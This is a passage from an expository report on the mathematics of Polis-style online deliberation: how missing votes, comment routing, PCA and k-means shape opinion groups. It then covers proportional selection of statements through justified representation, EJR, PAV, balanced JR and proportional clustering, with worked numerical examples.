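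Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They call a statement ambiguous if people disagree about what it implies in concrete cases. Raters judge whether the statement permits a case and whether it prohibits the case, and the two answers are combined into one judgment. If x is the average judgment that the case is permitted, the disagreement is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion is evenly divided. The statement's ambiguity is the average disagreement over all cases. For a Polis conversation about Uber, language models wrote 60 cases and played the parts of 30 raters.

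Dong and colleagues expected ambiguous statements to attract wider agreement, but found no such relationship in two large public discussions. Ambiguity seemed to soften strong agreement without winning over opponents. This is evidence against the claim that a statement can easily get a high score by being vague, although the raters were simulated and the researchers compared them with human raters in only one policy area. A statement can also be bland without being ambiguous. "Drivers must hold a valid licence" is clear, but a transport ministry would learn nothing new from it.

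In a 2018 conversation, residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, discussed how to improve the area. The developers later used the data in experiments in which they asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write new statements that were likely to win consensus. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) compares Claude's statements with the ten residents' statements that had the highest ratio of agree to disagree votes. Claude wrote, for example, that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". The residents wanted new developments to take account of traffic (656 agreed, 20 disagreed), internet rates to become more competitive (481 to 17), and officials to abstain from votes on projects in which they had connections (509 to 23).

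These popular statements are specific, and some criticise the local government. Connor ranks them by total votes, not by group-aware consensus, but they drew so few disagree votes that no large group can have firmly opposed them. The blandness in this case came from the language model, Claude, which wrote its statements from its own general summary of the conversation. The developers could not test those statements on residents.

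### A disputed idea of consensus

Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, also objects to the word "consensus". In the tradition of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, people reach consensus by discussing reasons with each other. She argues that Polis's developers instead treat it as a pattern already present in the votes, which software can reveal. Christopher Small, one of the founders, said in a talk that common ground between the sides appears when you take out the "political manoeuvrings" and "backroom dealings". Connor argues that this view treats conflicts of interest as noise, and that adding language models would create "illusions of consensus".

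Her evidence comes mainly from interviews, lectures, papers and press coverage, so it concerns how people present Polis more than how the score performs. She describes "consensus comments" as those with the most agree votes in each group, which matches neither representativeness nor group-aware consensus. Her main argument does not depend on this definition, because both calculations use votes that people cast without talking to each other.

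The criticism began with Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam. He told Connor that the association had stopped using Polis after one trial. He said Polis had identified consensus among statements that were unrelated in substance, and he thought real consensus required people to meet. Concerns about data protection also contributed to the decision. Connor found no other public criticism of this kind.

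Part of his complaint is mathematically sound. Polis scores each statement separately, so a list of high-scoring statements may not reflect any one participant's views. If ten statements each have 90% support in every group, a different tenth of the participants may reject each one, so nobody supports all ten. This is a serious problem if a convener presents the list as a joint programme, but a minor one if the convener only uses it to set the agenda for a meeting.

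Nobody at the Computational Democracy Project replied when Connor tried to contact them, but several of the project's pages deal with related questions. Its *FAQ* says that a conversation could split evenly on every statement, but that this "never seems to" happen because some statements always attract a majority or nearly everyone. The *FAQ* gives no figures, and the claim proves less than it appears to, because among hundreds of statements a few are likely to be popular in almost any crowd.

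Routing favours popular statements as well as divisive ones. The formula that Small and colleagues published multiplies a statement's priority by the square of its estimated rate of agreement. Other things being equal, a statement with 80% support is four times as likely to come up next as one with 40%.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* accepts that observers may reasonably ask whether Polis is meant to survey a population or to develop consensus, especially since participants may see results while they vote. The project's *Introduction* to its methods guide promises a discussion of "the danger of engineering false consensus" and says that Polis, used well, "both depicts and produces the public will". If so, a report cannot independently measure how much agreement existed before the conversation began.

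## What the mathematics implies for missing votes and the number of groups

Several weaknesses of Polis's method follow from the arithmetic alone, so they would exist even if every participant voted honestly and every convener were neutral. Other methods avoid some of these weaknesses, but each has its own drawbacks.

### Inactive participants look like moderates

Even after the rescaling described earlier, people with few votes remain too close to the centre. If someone has voted on a share q of the statements, chosen at random, imputation shrinks their distance from the centre to an average of q times what it would be if they had voted on every statement. Rescaling multiplies this distance by only √(1/q), which leaves them at √q times the full distance.

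How much this matters depends partly on how many statements the convener allows. Gelauff distinguishes conversations that people can finish, in which the median participant answered 93% of the available statements, from open-ended ones, in which the median participant answered 15%. If votes are missing by chance, these two participants would end up at 96% and 39% of their full distance from the centre. Someone who has cast the minimum of seven votes in a conversation with 98 statements would end up at 27%.

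A stronger correction would create the opposite error for people whose votes do not line up with the axis. Their votes partly cancel out, so their typical distance from the centre grows only with the square root of the number of votes. The square-root factor is right for them, but people who consistently take one side need the full factor of 1/q. Seven votes are often too few to show which factor a person needs.

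This can create groups even when votes are missing purely by chance. For example, two camps of 50 people might disagree on all 100 statements, with half of each camp voting on everything and the other half voting on ten statements picked at random. On the first axis, the full voters are at about −10 and 10 and the others at about −3.2 and 3.2. Along this axis, the silhouette coefficient is 0.72 for two groups and 1 for four, so the best-scoring map divides each camp into its more active and less active members. By a rough calculation, scatter on the second axis would narrow the difference but not reverse it.

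A convener could spot this error, because Polis computes each group's support from the votes people actually cast, and the two halves of a camp would support the same statements. The error is harder to spot when people's opinions are related to how much they vote. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) report in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* that participants in some opinion groups tend to vote more than those in others. They add that over 90% of the vote matrix may be empty in large conversations, where there are thousands of statements and most participants vote on fewer than 100.

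Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, also objects to imputation on democratic grounds, because it attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. In Polis, these imputed attitudes help determine who belongs to which group, and so whose real votes the software counts together.

### Fitting a model to real votes only

Latent-factor models avoid filling the empty cells before they place people on a scale. Community Notes, the system on X described above, predicts how user u will rate note n with this formula, as given by Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*:

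predicted rating = m + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here m is a constant, i_u reflects how favourably the user rates notes in general, and i_n is the note's helpfulness score. The last term multiplies the user's position on a scale by the note's position, so it is positive when both are on the same side. The program looks for the values that bring the predictions closest to the ratings people gave, ignoring empty cells.

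The model still needs enough ratings. Many different positions can fit a handful of votes equally well, so models of this kind usually penalise large values, which again pulls inactive users towards zero. Revel and Pénigaud raise a more serious worry in a footnote, which they credit to two colleagues. As far as they understand the procedure, it produces polarised positions even if the ratings contain no polarisation. They do not demonstrate this, but if they are right, the model would find two sides whether or not they exist, which is also the main fault of k-means.

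Leaving out the empty cells is also safe only if the missing votes would have followed the same pattern as the votes cast, which Polis's comment routing makes unlikely.

### The routing formula

Polis picks each participant's next statement at random, but with unequal odds. A statement's chance is proportional to its priority, which Small and colleagues define in their 2021 paper and Gelauff confirmed in the source code:

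priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−N/5))]²

N is the number of votes on the statement. The agreement rate a and the pass rate p are calculated with 1 added to the numerator and 2 to the denominator, as in the group estimates. E is the statement's extremity, its distance from the centre of the map. The last factor favours new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten. Statements about the voters themselves have a fixed priority of 49.

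The following priorities exclude the author's automatic agree vote and are based on an assumed extremity of 1 for the divided statement. The other statements have an extremity of 0 because PCA gives no weight to a statement on which everyone votes the same way.

| Votes so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 7.6 |
| 10 agree | 6.4 |
| 10 disagree | 0.05 |
| 10 pass | 0.0004 |

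A statement with ten agree votes has an agreement rate of 11/12, and one with ten disagree votes has a rate of 1/12. The first rate is 11 times the second, and squaring that ratio makes the first statement 121 times as likely to come up next. Gelauff, who made this calculation, finds that it is 961 times as likely after thirty votes on each statement.

These figures apply to unanimous votes. When votes are nearly unanimous, a statement that most people reject is further from the centre than one that most people support, and this extremity partly offsets its unpopularity. For two statements with the same PCA weight as the divided one in the table, nine agree votes and one disagree vote give a priority only about 4.6 times as high as one agree vote and nine disagree votes.

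Early passes lower a statement's priority the most. Three passes on a new statement cut its priority from 5.1 to 0.06, and Gelauff warns that participants may rarely see such a statement again. The formula doesn't distinguish between the possible reasons for those passes, such as the statement being badly worded or concerning a minority that none of the first three people belonged to.

Statements have unequal odds of being shown because participants have limited time. A statement that everybody rejects reveals little about who agrees with whom, and people may leave if they see many unclear ones. But which votes are missing then depends on the votes already cast, so they are not missing by chance.

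Routing can also reinforce the existing map. A statement that only a tenth of the participants have voted on contributes about a tenth of the variation it would if everyone had voted, because all the imputed cells are identical. It therefore gets a small PCA weight, which gives it a low extremity and fewer future votes. A division that emerges late in a conversation has to overcome this disadvantage before it can affect the axes. The developers acknowledge some of this, saying that their method makes no adjustment for statements with few votes, that older statements collect a disproportionate share of votes, and that the bonus for new statements should probably depend on how many statements there are.

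As a safeguard, Polis keeps the relative odds of being shown any two statements the same for every participant at any given moment. Small and colleagues explain that otherwise one opinion group might see a statement more often than another, which would distort the statement's overall total. However, people who arrive on different days still choose from different sets of statements. Agora lets participants decide the order themselves. This removes the effects of the formula, but people may then vote mainly on the topics they care about, which would also leave votes missing in a pattern.

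### Predicting the missing votes

Software can fill in a missing vote by estimating how that person would have voted, instead of using the average. Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, does this with a latent-factor model that also uses the wording of statements. It converts each statement into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so it can use votes on one statement to predict votes on a similar one. Revel and Pénigaud give its reported accuracy as 75 to 80%.

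This accuracy is hard to judge without a baseline. If four out of five votes on a typical statement go the same way, a program that always predicts the majority vote is right 80% of the time without using any information about individual participants. Filling in a sparse matrix can also produce more wrong predictions than there are real votes. If 90% of the cells were empty and 80% of the predictions were correct, 18% of all cells would contain a wrong prediction and 10% a real vote.

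In 2023, the developers of Polis gave a language model a participant's earlier votes and asked it whether that person would agree with another statement. Small and colleagues found its probabilities almost perfectly calibrated, so when it gave participants a 90% chance of agreeing, about 90% of them did. It was at least 90% confident in most cases.

However, calibration is an average, so it can hide errors about particular kinds of people. A model might be too confident about a conservative who supports marijuana legalisation and too cautious about one who opposes it, and the two errors would cancel out. Small and colleagues warn that models may systematically misrepresent people whose views do not fit the usual ideological combinations, who are the people a wiki survey should be able to discover. Newer models probably predict better, but higher average accuracy would not remove this risk.

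The authors suggest reporting real and predicted totals side by side, or using only high-confidence predictions. They also see a use in routing, where Polis could save participants' time by asking each person about the statements on which the model is least certain. Polis would then have to give up the equal odds that keep the raw totals comparable, and rely on predictions to correct them. The authors firmly reject using predictions to replace participants.

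Grossi's objection to imputation applies more strongly to predictions than to column averages because a prediction, unlike an average, assigns a specific opinion to a person, and a platform may then count it as support. He also argues that nobody can in practice replicate the computation of a large language model, which makes its output hard to justify to the people it affects. He would therefore prefer a simpler algorithm for important decisions, even if its results are less accurate. This preference is reasonable when a report is presented as the public's view. The case for it is weaker when a platform uses predictions only to choose the next question, because participants still give the answer themselves.

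### What PCA does to the votes

PCA works well for continuous measurements such as height and weight. Grossi argues that it suits binary data poorly, and the same problem applies to Polis, where each vote has three possible values.

Suppose five people differ only in how strictly they want to regulate Uber. Each supports all measures up to a certain point and rejects the stricter ones.

| | Require insurance | Require a licence | Limit the number of cars | Ban Uber | First axis | Second axis |
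|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.95 | −0.87 |
| Person 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.20 | 0.33 |
| Person 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Person 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| Person 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.95 | −0.87 |

The five people differ on only one disagreement, but PCA finds a second axis that captures 18% of the variation, against 65% for the first. On the map, they form an arch, with the moderates at the top and both extremes at the bottom. A single straight axis cannot fully represent a scale on which support switches abruptly from yes to no, so the variation it misses appears as another dimension.

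Something similar may have happened in Taiwan's Uber conversation. Small and colleagues linked its second axis to regulation and noticed that the people most opposed to regulation tended to be the most staunchly for or against Uber. An arch would look like this, although the pattern may also reflect real opinions. Before naming a second axis, a convener should check whether one end of it simply contains the moderates from the first.

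Political scientists have models designed for yes-or-no votes. One of these, DW-NOMINATE, places legislators according to their roll-call votes, and the Polis developers describe it as closely related to their method. It assumes that the chance of a yes vote rises or falls along a curve, so it handles thresholds better than PCA. However, it takes longer to calculate, assumes a particular shape for the curve and requires a separate decision about what a pass means.

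PCA also gives more weight to issues that have more statements. Suppose participants are divided equally deeply over two unrelated issues, with eight statements about the first and two about the second. The first issue then accounts for 80% of the variation and determines the main axis. Small and colleagues argued in 2023 that this is partly desirable, since people may write more about what matters to them, but that it could be exploited to entrench divisive issues and drown out new ones. They proposed giving less weight to statements that resemble many others. Measuring resemblance would require a language model, and in their experiments a statement and its opposite scored as almost identical on this kind of measure.

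A two-dimensional map can also show a large group's disagreements while leaving out a small group's, because every participant counts equally in the variation that PCA tries to capture. Grossi suggests, as an open problem, looking for a map that "fairly represents" everyone's attitudes, for example by limiting how badly it may represent any group. One difficulty is that the algorithm would need the groups that deserve protection as input before it draws the map that is supposed to reveal them.

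UMAP, a popular alternative to PCA, links each person to their nearest neighbours and draws a map that keeps neighbours close together, rather than projecting everyone onto straight axes. It can therefore show curved patterns and small groups that PCA would hide. But the gaps between its clusters are hard to interpret, the result depends on settings such as the number of neighbours, and it can make random data look clustered. It also requires measuring how close people are to each other, which is difficult when two people have answered different statements.

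### Groups in a population without camps

The silhouette coefficient does not stop k-means from dividing an evenly spread crowd. If participants are spread evenly along a line from one opinion to its opposite, the average coefficient is 0.63 with two groups and 0.59 with three, so Polis would choose two. If there were two camps, with a gap between them as wide as each camp, the average coefficient would be 0.83. Polis does not require a minimum coefficient, so it would report two opinion groups in either case.

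The silhouette coefficient is also known to favour compact, round clusters, so it may split an elongated camp or an arch. Because it averages over people, small camps are easy to miss. If separating a camp with 5% of the participants raises its members' scores from 0.2 to 0.8, this adds 0.03 to the overall average. But it also lowers the scores of their former neighbours, who now have another cluster close by. A drop of 0.04 among the other 95% is enough to cancel the gain, so Polis would keep the small camp inside a larger group.

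To check whether the groups reflect a real division, analysts could simulate participants who have no camps but leave the same cells empty, run the same calculation and compare the scores. If the real conversation scores no higher, the number of groups is poor evidence of a division. Polis does not currently make this comparison, which takes extra work and requires deciding what opinions without camps look like.

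K-means can still find a politically meaningful division without using data on anyone's party. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) applied it to 14 political questions from American election surveys between 1988 and 2024, always with two clusters. One cluster was consistently more left-wing than the other, and over time more people in each identified with the expected party and ideology. The distance between the clusters' average positions grew from 0.22 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distances between self-described Democrats and Republicans, and between liberals and conservatives, also grew.

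Reducing the data to two dimensions did little harm in these surveys. Young and colleagues normally used three, and the resulting polarisation scores correlated at 0.995 or higher with scores from two dimensions or from the unreduced data. This is reassuring about PCA in general, but the scores describe whole samples, so the correlation does not show that each person stayed in the same cluster. The surveys also had a far smaller share of missing answers than a Polis conversation. In the American data, the median share was about 11%, and participants had no influence on the questions.

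The study fixed K at two, so it could not test whether two camps existed, and its international results suggest caution about assuming they did. In 247 samples from 105 countries, the clusters' centres (their members' average positions) were typically 0.18 apart, about the same as the average distance of 0.20 between members and their own cluster's centre. Polis could publish both figures with every report to help readers judge how distinct the groups are.

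### Other ways to form groups

Density-based clustering groups people in crowded areas of the map and leaves everyone else unassigned. It can find a single group, which k-means in Polis cannot, and it would not force Farid from the pet example to join the dog people or the cat people. But someone has to decide how crowded an area must be and how many people make a group. Many participants may end up in no group, which is awkward for a platform that promises to represent everyone. Missing votes also affect density, so a dense area near the centre may contain like-minded moderates or people who left early.

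Graph clustering can find groups without a map by linking participants who voted alike on the statements they both saw, then looking for sets of people with more links among themselves than chance would produce. This avoids having to fill in missing votes, but in a sparse conversation, two participants may have few statements in common. In Gelauff's data, the median open-ended conversation has 208 statements, and the median participant casts 27 votes in the first session. If those votes were spread at random, two such people would share only 3.5 statements on average and could easily agree on all of them by coincidence. Some common graph methods also find communities in random networks, so their results need to be checked against chance as much as those of k-means do.

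Grossi raises a different concern about k-means. It minimises the total squared distance between people and their group's centre, so it may leave some people far from the centre that is supposed to represent them. Fair clustering algorithms try to prevent this, and some can guarantee that sufficiently large sets of similar people get a cluster centre near them. Choosing the right guarantee for a public consultation is a political question, and Grossi lists it among the problems that still need work. None of these guarantees can correct positions that are wrong because of missing votes.

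A platform can also define the groups in advance. Remesh, for example, compares support across demographic groups, so it doesn't need to choose K. Whoever defines the categories sets the number of groups instead, and the comparison may miss disagreements that don't follow age, sex or party lines.

### What the platforms use now

Polis still relies on PCA and k-means, according to Gelauff's account of August 2026. Its developers had written five years earlier that they hoped to adopt more principled methods for missing data. Agora and Voxit instead use Red Dwarf, which may avoid particular bugs. But when a platform uses Red Dwarf to reproduce Polis's groups, imputation, the restriction to two axes and the minimum of two groups still affect the results. Agora also offers other methods, so two platforms can both advertise Polis-style opinion groups and divide the same participants differently.

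## Groups defined by shared approval

Voting theory offers a way to choose representative statements without dividing the participants. This approach starts from cohesive groups, which are large sets of people who approve the same statement. Theorists developed it for committee elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) observe in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that picking a few statements from a Polis conversation is the same task, with statements as the candidates and agree votes as the approvals.

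The result is a slate of s statements that should represent all n participants. If each place on the slate represents an equal share of the participants, any n/s people who all approve the same statement can claim a place, even though they may disagree about everything else.

Suppose a convener wants a slate of five from a conversation with 100 participants, so that 20 people are enough for a claim. Everyone votes on eleven statements (the votes are invented):

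| | Five A statements | Five B statements | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | agree | disagree | disagree |
| 40 people | disagree | agree | disagree |
| 10 people | pass | disagree | agree |
| 10 people | disagree | pass | agree |

If the platform reports two groups of fifty, the ten people who pass on A join the A supporters, and the ten who pass on B join the B supporters. X then has 20% support and 80% opposition in each group. Its representativeness is 1, so it is typical of neither. Its group-aware consensus score is only 0.045. That is still the highest score in this conversation, because each A and B statement has no support in one of the groups. Any statement with 30% support in both groups would score higher. A reader of the report would conclude that both sides reject X.

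But 20 people approve only X. If the slate contains only A and B statements, a fifth of the participants will have approved nothing on it.

Polis would choose two groups if it calculated the silhouette coefficient over the small clusters from the first k-means run, but four if it calculated it over individual people, because there are only four voting patterns. With four groups, X becomes typical of two groups of ten people. The 20 people who support X have the same claim in either case.

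### Justified representation

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, turned this kind of claim into an axiom. Let V_i be the set of statements that participant i approves, and W the slate. W satisfies justified representation (JR) if there is no group G of participants such that

- |G| ≥ n/s,
- some statement belongs to V_i for every i in G, and
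- V_i ∩ W is empty for every i in G.

In words, no n/s people who approve a common statement may all go without an approved statement on the slate.

The convener can easily test a slate by counting, for each statement not on it, the supporters who approve nothing on the slate. The slate fails JR exactly when one of these counts reaches n/s. For a slate of A and B statements, the count for X is 20, so JR requires X.

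Taking the most popular statements would leave X out, since every A and B statement has 40 supporters. Halpern and colleagues point out that even a large minority can be left out this way. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, the most popular statements may all come from the first set.

A simple procedure always finds a slate that satisfies JR. It picks the statement with the most supporters, sets those people aside, and repeats this with the remaining participants until it has picked s statements. If n/s people who support a common statement remained at the end, each pick must have removed at least n/s people, since that statement was available every time. The s picks would then have removed all n participants, so nobody could remain. In the example, the procedure picks an A statement, a B statement and X, after which everyone supports at least one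 statement on the slate.

JR does not restrict the last two places. A slate with one A statement, three B statements and X satisfies it, although A and B have equally many supporters. The axiom is weaker still when a conversation contains a very popular statement. If 85 of the 100 participants approved one statement, a slate of that statement and any four others would satisfy JR, because the other 15 people are too few to claim a place. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) makes a similar point about a slate of seven, where two popular opinions might be enough and the other five places could go to anything.

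The X supporters would also lose their claim if just one of them approved an A statement on the slate, because the remaining 19 would be too few.

### Larger groups and the harmonic score

Aziz and colleagues also proposed a stronger axiom, extended justified representation (EJR), under which larger groups can claim more places. A slate satisfies EJR if, for every whole number ℓ from 1 to s, every group G with

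- |G| ≥ ℓ × n/s and
- at least ℓ statements that all its members approve

contains someone who approves at least ℓ statements on the slate. With ℓ = 1, this is JR. The 40 A supporters amount to twice 20 and have five statements in common, so at least one of them must approve two statements on the slate. The same holds for the B supporters.

Proportional approval voting (PAV) always produces a slate that meets EJR. The Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed it in the nineteenth century. It chooses the slate with the highest score:

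score(W) = the sum, over all participants, of H(number of statements on W that the participant approves)

where H(p) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/p, and H(0) = 0. A person's first approved statement adds 1 to the score, the second adds 1/2 and the third 1/3. This is a harmonic score, named after the series of fractions.

| Slate | Score | JR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three A, two B | 133.3 | no | no |
| One A, three B, X | 133.3 | yes | no |
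| Two A, two B, X | 140 | yes | yes |

Choosing a third A statement would add only 40/3, or about 13.3, while choosing X would add 20. The declining fractions therefore stop the larger group from taking every place, even though each of its statements has twice as many supporters as X.

Aziz and Huang (2017), in *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation*, give a short proof that a slate meets EJR if no exchange of one statement for another would raise its score. Removing a statement lowers the score by 1/j for each person who approves it, where j is the number of statements on the slate that the person approves. Each person's contributions to the losses for those j statements add up to 1. The losses for all s statements on the slate therefore total at most n, so the smallest loss is at most n/s.

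Suppose that a group of ℓ × n/s people approves the same ℓ statements, but no member has ℓ approved statements on the slate. At least one of the shared statements must be missing. Adding it would raise each member's score by at least 1/ℓ, or at least n/s in total. Replacing the statement whose removal lowers the total score least with this one would therefore raise the total score, unless the loss and the gain are both exactly n/s. In that case, another exchange works, though proving this takes a slightly longer argument.

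The proof matters in practice because finding the highest-scoring slate is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large conversation. Aziz and Huang start with any slate and repeatedly make the best exchange until no exchange would raise the score by at least 1/(2s³). Their method finishes in a reasonable time and always produces a slate that meets EJR. Building the slate one statement at a time with the same fractions is simpler, but Aziz and colleagues report that this can violate even JR once the slate has six or more places.

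Checking whether a given slate meets EJR is also hard in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. Each supporter of a statement left off the slate adds 1/(j + 1) to that statement's total, where j is the number of slate statements the supporter approves. If no statement's total reaches n/s, the slate meets EJR. For the slate with two A statements, two B statements and X, another A or B statement totals 13.3, below the threshold of 20. A slate that fails this test may still meet EJR.

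PAV uses only the votes, so it may give a large group two statements with nearly the same meaning. Grossi contrasts PAV's harmonic score with a coverage score, which counts how many people approve at least one statement on the slate. Coverage rewards variety, but once the slate contains an A statement, a B statement and X, the coverage score is the same whichever statements fill the last two places.

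### Matching every participant to one statement

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) introduced balanced justified representation in *Generative Social Choice*. They use a language model to write new statements and to predict how each participant would rate a statement, from 0 to 6, on how well it captures their view. Their axiom therefore has to work with ratings as well as approval.

Let u_i(c) be participant i's rating of statement c. A slate satisfies balanced JR if it is possible to match every participant i to one statement ω(i) on the slate such that

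- each statement receives n/s participants, rounded up or down, and
- there is no group G of at least n/s people, no statement c and no rating θ for which every member has u_i(c) ≥ θ and u_i(ω(i)) < θ.

Each statement on the slate represents an equal share of the participants. There is no group of that size whose members all rate the same other statement at or above some level while each rates the statement representing them below that level.

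With agree votes only, a rating is 1 for approval and 0 for everything else. In the earlier slate of one A statement, three B statements and X, the A statement can represent only 20 of the 40 A supporters. The other 20 are assigned statements they don't approve, although they all approve A, so the slate violates balanced JR. With two A statements, two B statements and X, everybody gets a statement they approve. Balancing also limits a consensus statement to representing 20 people, however many agree with it, so it can't satisfy everyone's claim to representation by itself.

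Fish and colleagues prove that a slate with this property always exists. Their procedure finds the statement and the group of n/s remaining people for which the lowest rating in the group is as high as possible. It matches these people to that statement, sets them aside and repeats. Without the common rating θ, the axiom can be impossible to satisfy. Any n/s people could then object if they all preferred some other statement to the ones they were matched to, and Fish and colleagues construct a case with six participants in which every slate of three statements meets such an objection.

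Balanced JR implies JR, but it neither implies EJR nor follows from it. Fish and colleagues show the difference with two people and a slate with two places. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and both people rate each of two compromises 2. The ratings version of EJR adds up each person's ratings of the whole slate, so it favours the compromises (2 + 2 rather than 3 + 0). Balanced JR selects the specific statements because each person then has one they rate 3.

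This argument works only if each statement expresses a whole viewpoint, as the statements in Fish and colleagues' trial on abortion policy did. Polis statements are usually too short for that. Matching Carla from the pet conversation to "Pets should see a vet every year" would ignore her preference for dogs. EJR seems to fit Polis better because it lets several short statements represent the same person. Fish and colleagues argue, however, that representing each person with several statements would have filled their own slates with vague, inoffensive statements.

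Conveners should also check which version of balanced JR a program uses. Hafid and colleagues restate it for agree votes, but as written, their condition rules out any slate that omits a statement with at least n/s supporters. In the hundred-person example, all eleven statements have that many supporters but a slate holds only five, so no slate could qualify. Fish and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it doesn't count people as having a complaint if they approve the statement assigned to them.

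When a language model writes the slate, it may mispredict people's ratings, and the guarantee then fails. Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on the slate alongside their own statements, and adopting it only if none of those statements reveals a violation of the guarantee. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), proves weaker guarantees that allow for limited error. It also covers statements with different costs that must fit within a budget.

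### What happens to disagree and pass votes

JR and EJR use only agree votes, so a disagree vote and a pass both count as not approving the statement. If the 80 people who disagree with X had passed on it instead, X would have the same claim to a place.

Whether X belongs on the slate depends on what the slate is for. A summary of opinions should include X because a fifth of the participants support it, and reporting this doesn't harm its opponents. If the slate is a list of rules that will apply to everyone, the 80 people who object have a much stronger case against including it. Subtracting disagree votes from agree votes wouldn't solve the problem. Every A and B statement also has more opponents (50) than supporters (40), so the slate would be empty.

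In *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (2025), Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues study how to keep proportionality when people can vote against candidates. They formalise one interpretation in which voters care as much about keeping out a candidate they reject as about electing one they approve. They propose axioms for this setting and adapt PAV and other rules to it. For Polis, a convener would still have to decide how to treat a pass, since it expresses neither support nor opposition.

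### Similar people and people with a common cause

The ten people who pass on A are closer to the A supporters than to the other ten X supporters. With votes coded as +1, 0 and −1, they differ from the A supporters by 1 on each of the five A statements and by 2 on X, so the distance is √(5 × 1 + 4), or 3. They agree with the other X supporters about X but differ from them by 1 on each of the ten A and B statements, so the distance is √10, or about 3.2.

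K-means is therefore likely to place them with the A supporters, although they share only a rejection of B and approve none of the same statements. If there had been only three A and three B statements, the distances would have been 2.6 and 2.4, and the X supporters would have been closer to each other. The number of statements that people happen to write about A and B thus affects whose votes look similar, but it doesn't affect the 20 people's claim to X.

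Participants can form a cluster simply because they reject the same statements. Suppose fifty participants each write one statement, agree with their own and reject the other 49. Any two of them cast the same vote on 48 of the 50 statements, so they might well form one opinion group. But no statement has more than one supporter, so a convener could identify statements the group opposes but none that it supports.

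Cohesive groups can overlap under JR, so David from the pet conversation can count toward both the group that approves the statement about cats and the group that approves the one about rabbits.

The axioms also don't require a number of groups. Unlike K, the threshold n/s depends only on the number of participants and the length of the slate. The choice of length still matters. With four places instead of five, the threshold rises to 25, and the X supporters lose their claim. But a convener can announce s before the first vote, and anyone with the data can check the result.

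### What a map offers

Cohesive groups are of little use for describing a conversation because there are so many of them. The 40 A supporters alone can form more than 137 billion different groups of 20, each large enough to qualify for a place. The test for JR avoids listing these groups by counting the supporters of each statement, but no report could display them all. A map with two or three outlined groups gives readers an overview and shows participants where they stand.

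The slate also doesn't show that A supporters reject every B statement or that most people oppose X. The same two A statements, two B statements and X could come from a public that is calmly interested in five different topics. Polis also uses disagree votes, so its report can show that people who support A usually reject B, which a mediator needs to know when preparing a meeting.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) observes that explicit rules, including bridging scores and JR, enforce a particular account of representation but make the result easier to interpret. A platform could combine methods: keep the opinion groups to describe disagreement, select the statements with PAV, and publish the JR test result for any shorter list a convener compiles by hand.

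### Clustering with a guarantee for large groups

Some of the fair clustering algorithms mentioned earlier apply a similar size threshold to people's positions, so that any n/K people who are close enough together are entitled to a centre near them. *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* (Kellerhals and Peters, 2023) connects this idea to JR by treating each participant as approving every possible centre within a distance y. The chosen centres satisfy the paper's "metric JR" if they satisfy JR for every value of y.

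An algorithm called Greedy Capture finds such centres. It draws a circle around every possible centre and grows all the circles at the same speed. As soon as a circle contains n/K people who do not yet have a centre, the algorithm opens a centre there and assigns those people to it. The circle keeps growing, and the centre also takes anyone else without a centre whom the circle reaches. The algorithm stops when everyone has a centre, and it may open fewer than K.

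K-means offers no such protection. Kellerhals and Peters prove that with metric JR, no n/K people can find another centre that is more than 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times closer to every one of them. If every participant's position is a possible centre, metric JR also guarantees each participant a centre within twice the radius of the smallest circle around them that contains n/K people, including themselves.

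In the hundred-person example with K set to five, 20 people can again claim a centre. If only participants' own positions can serve as centres, Greedy Capture immediately opens one for the 40 A supporters, who all share a position, and one for the 40 B supporters. When the circles reach a radius of 3.0, the A centre captures the ten people who pass on A, and the B centre captures the other ten. The X supporters would have needed a radius of 3.2 to form a group around one of their own positions, so the result is the same two groups of fifty as before.

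If a centre can be anywhere, the point halfway between the two sets of ten reaches all 20 X supporters at a radius of 1.6, so they get their own centre. It represents an imaginary person who supports X and leans against both A and B. Greedy Capture can be very hard to compute when the possible centres are unlimited. Kellerhals and Peters show that using only the participants' positions as possible centres still gives a guarantee, but with a factor of 3 instead of 2.4. The X supporters are 1.9 times as far from the A and B centres as from the halfway point. This is below both factors, so both guarantees hold even when the X supporters have no centre of their own.

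The approach also does not ensure that larger groups get more centres. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 10,000 people at one point, 1,000 at another, and eleven centres to place. Putting one centre at the large group and ten at the small one satisfies the usual definition of proportional fairness, because everyone has a centre at distance zero. This is harmless on a map, where one centre can describe 10,000 identical people, but not when each centre is a delegate with one vote. For choosing delegates, the paper proposes a stronger axiom that gives groups centres in proportion to their size.

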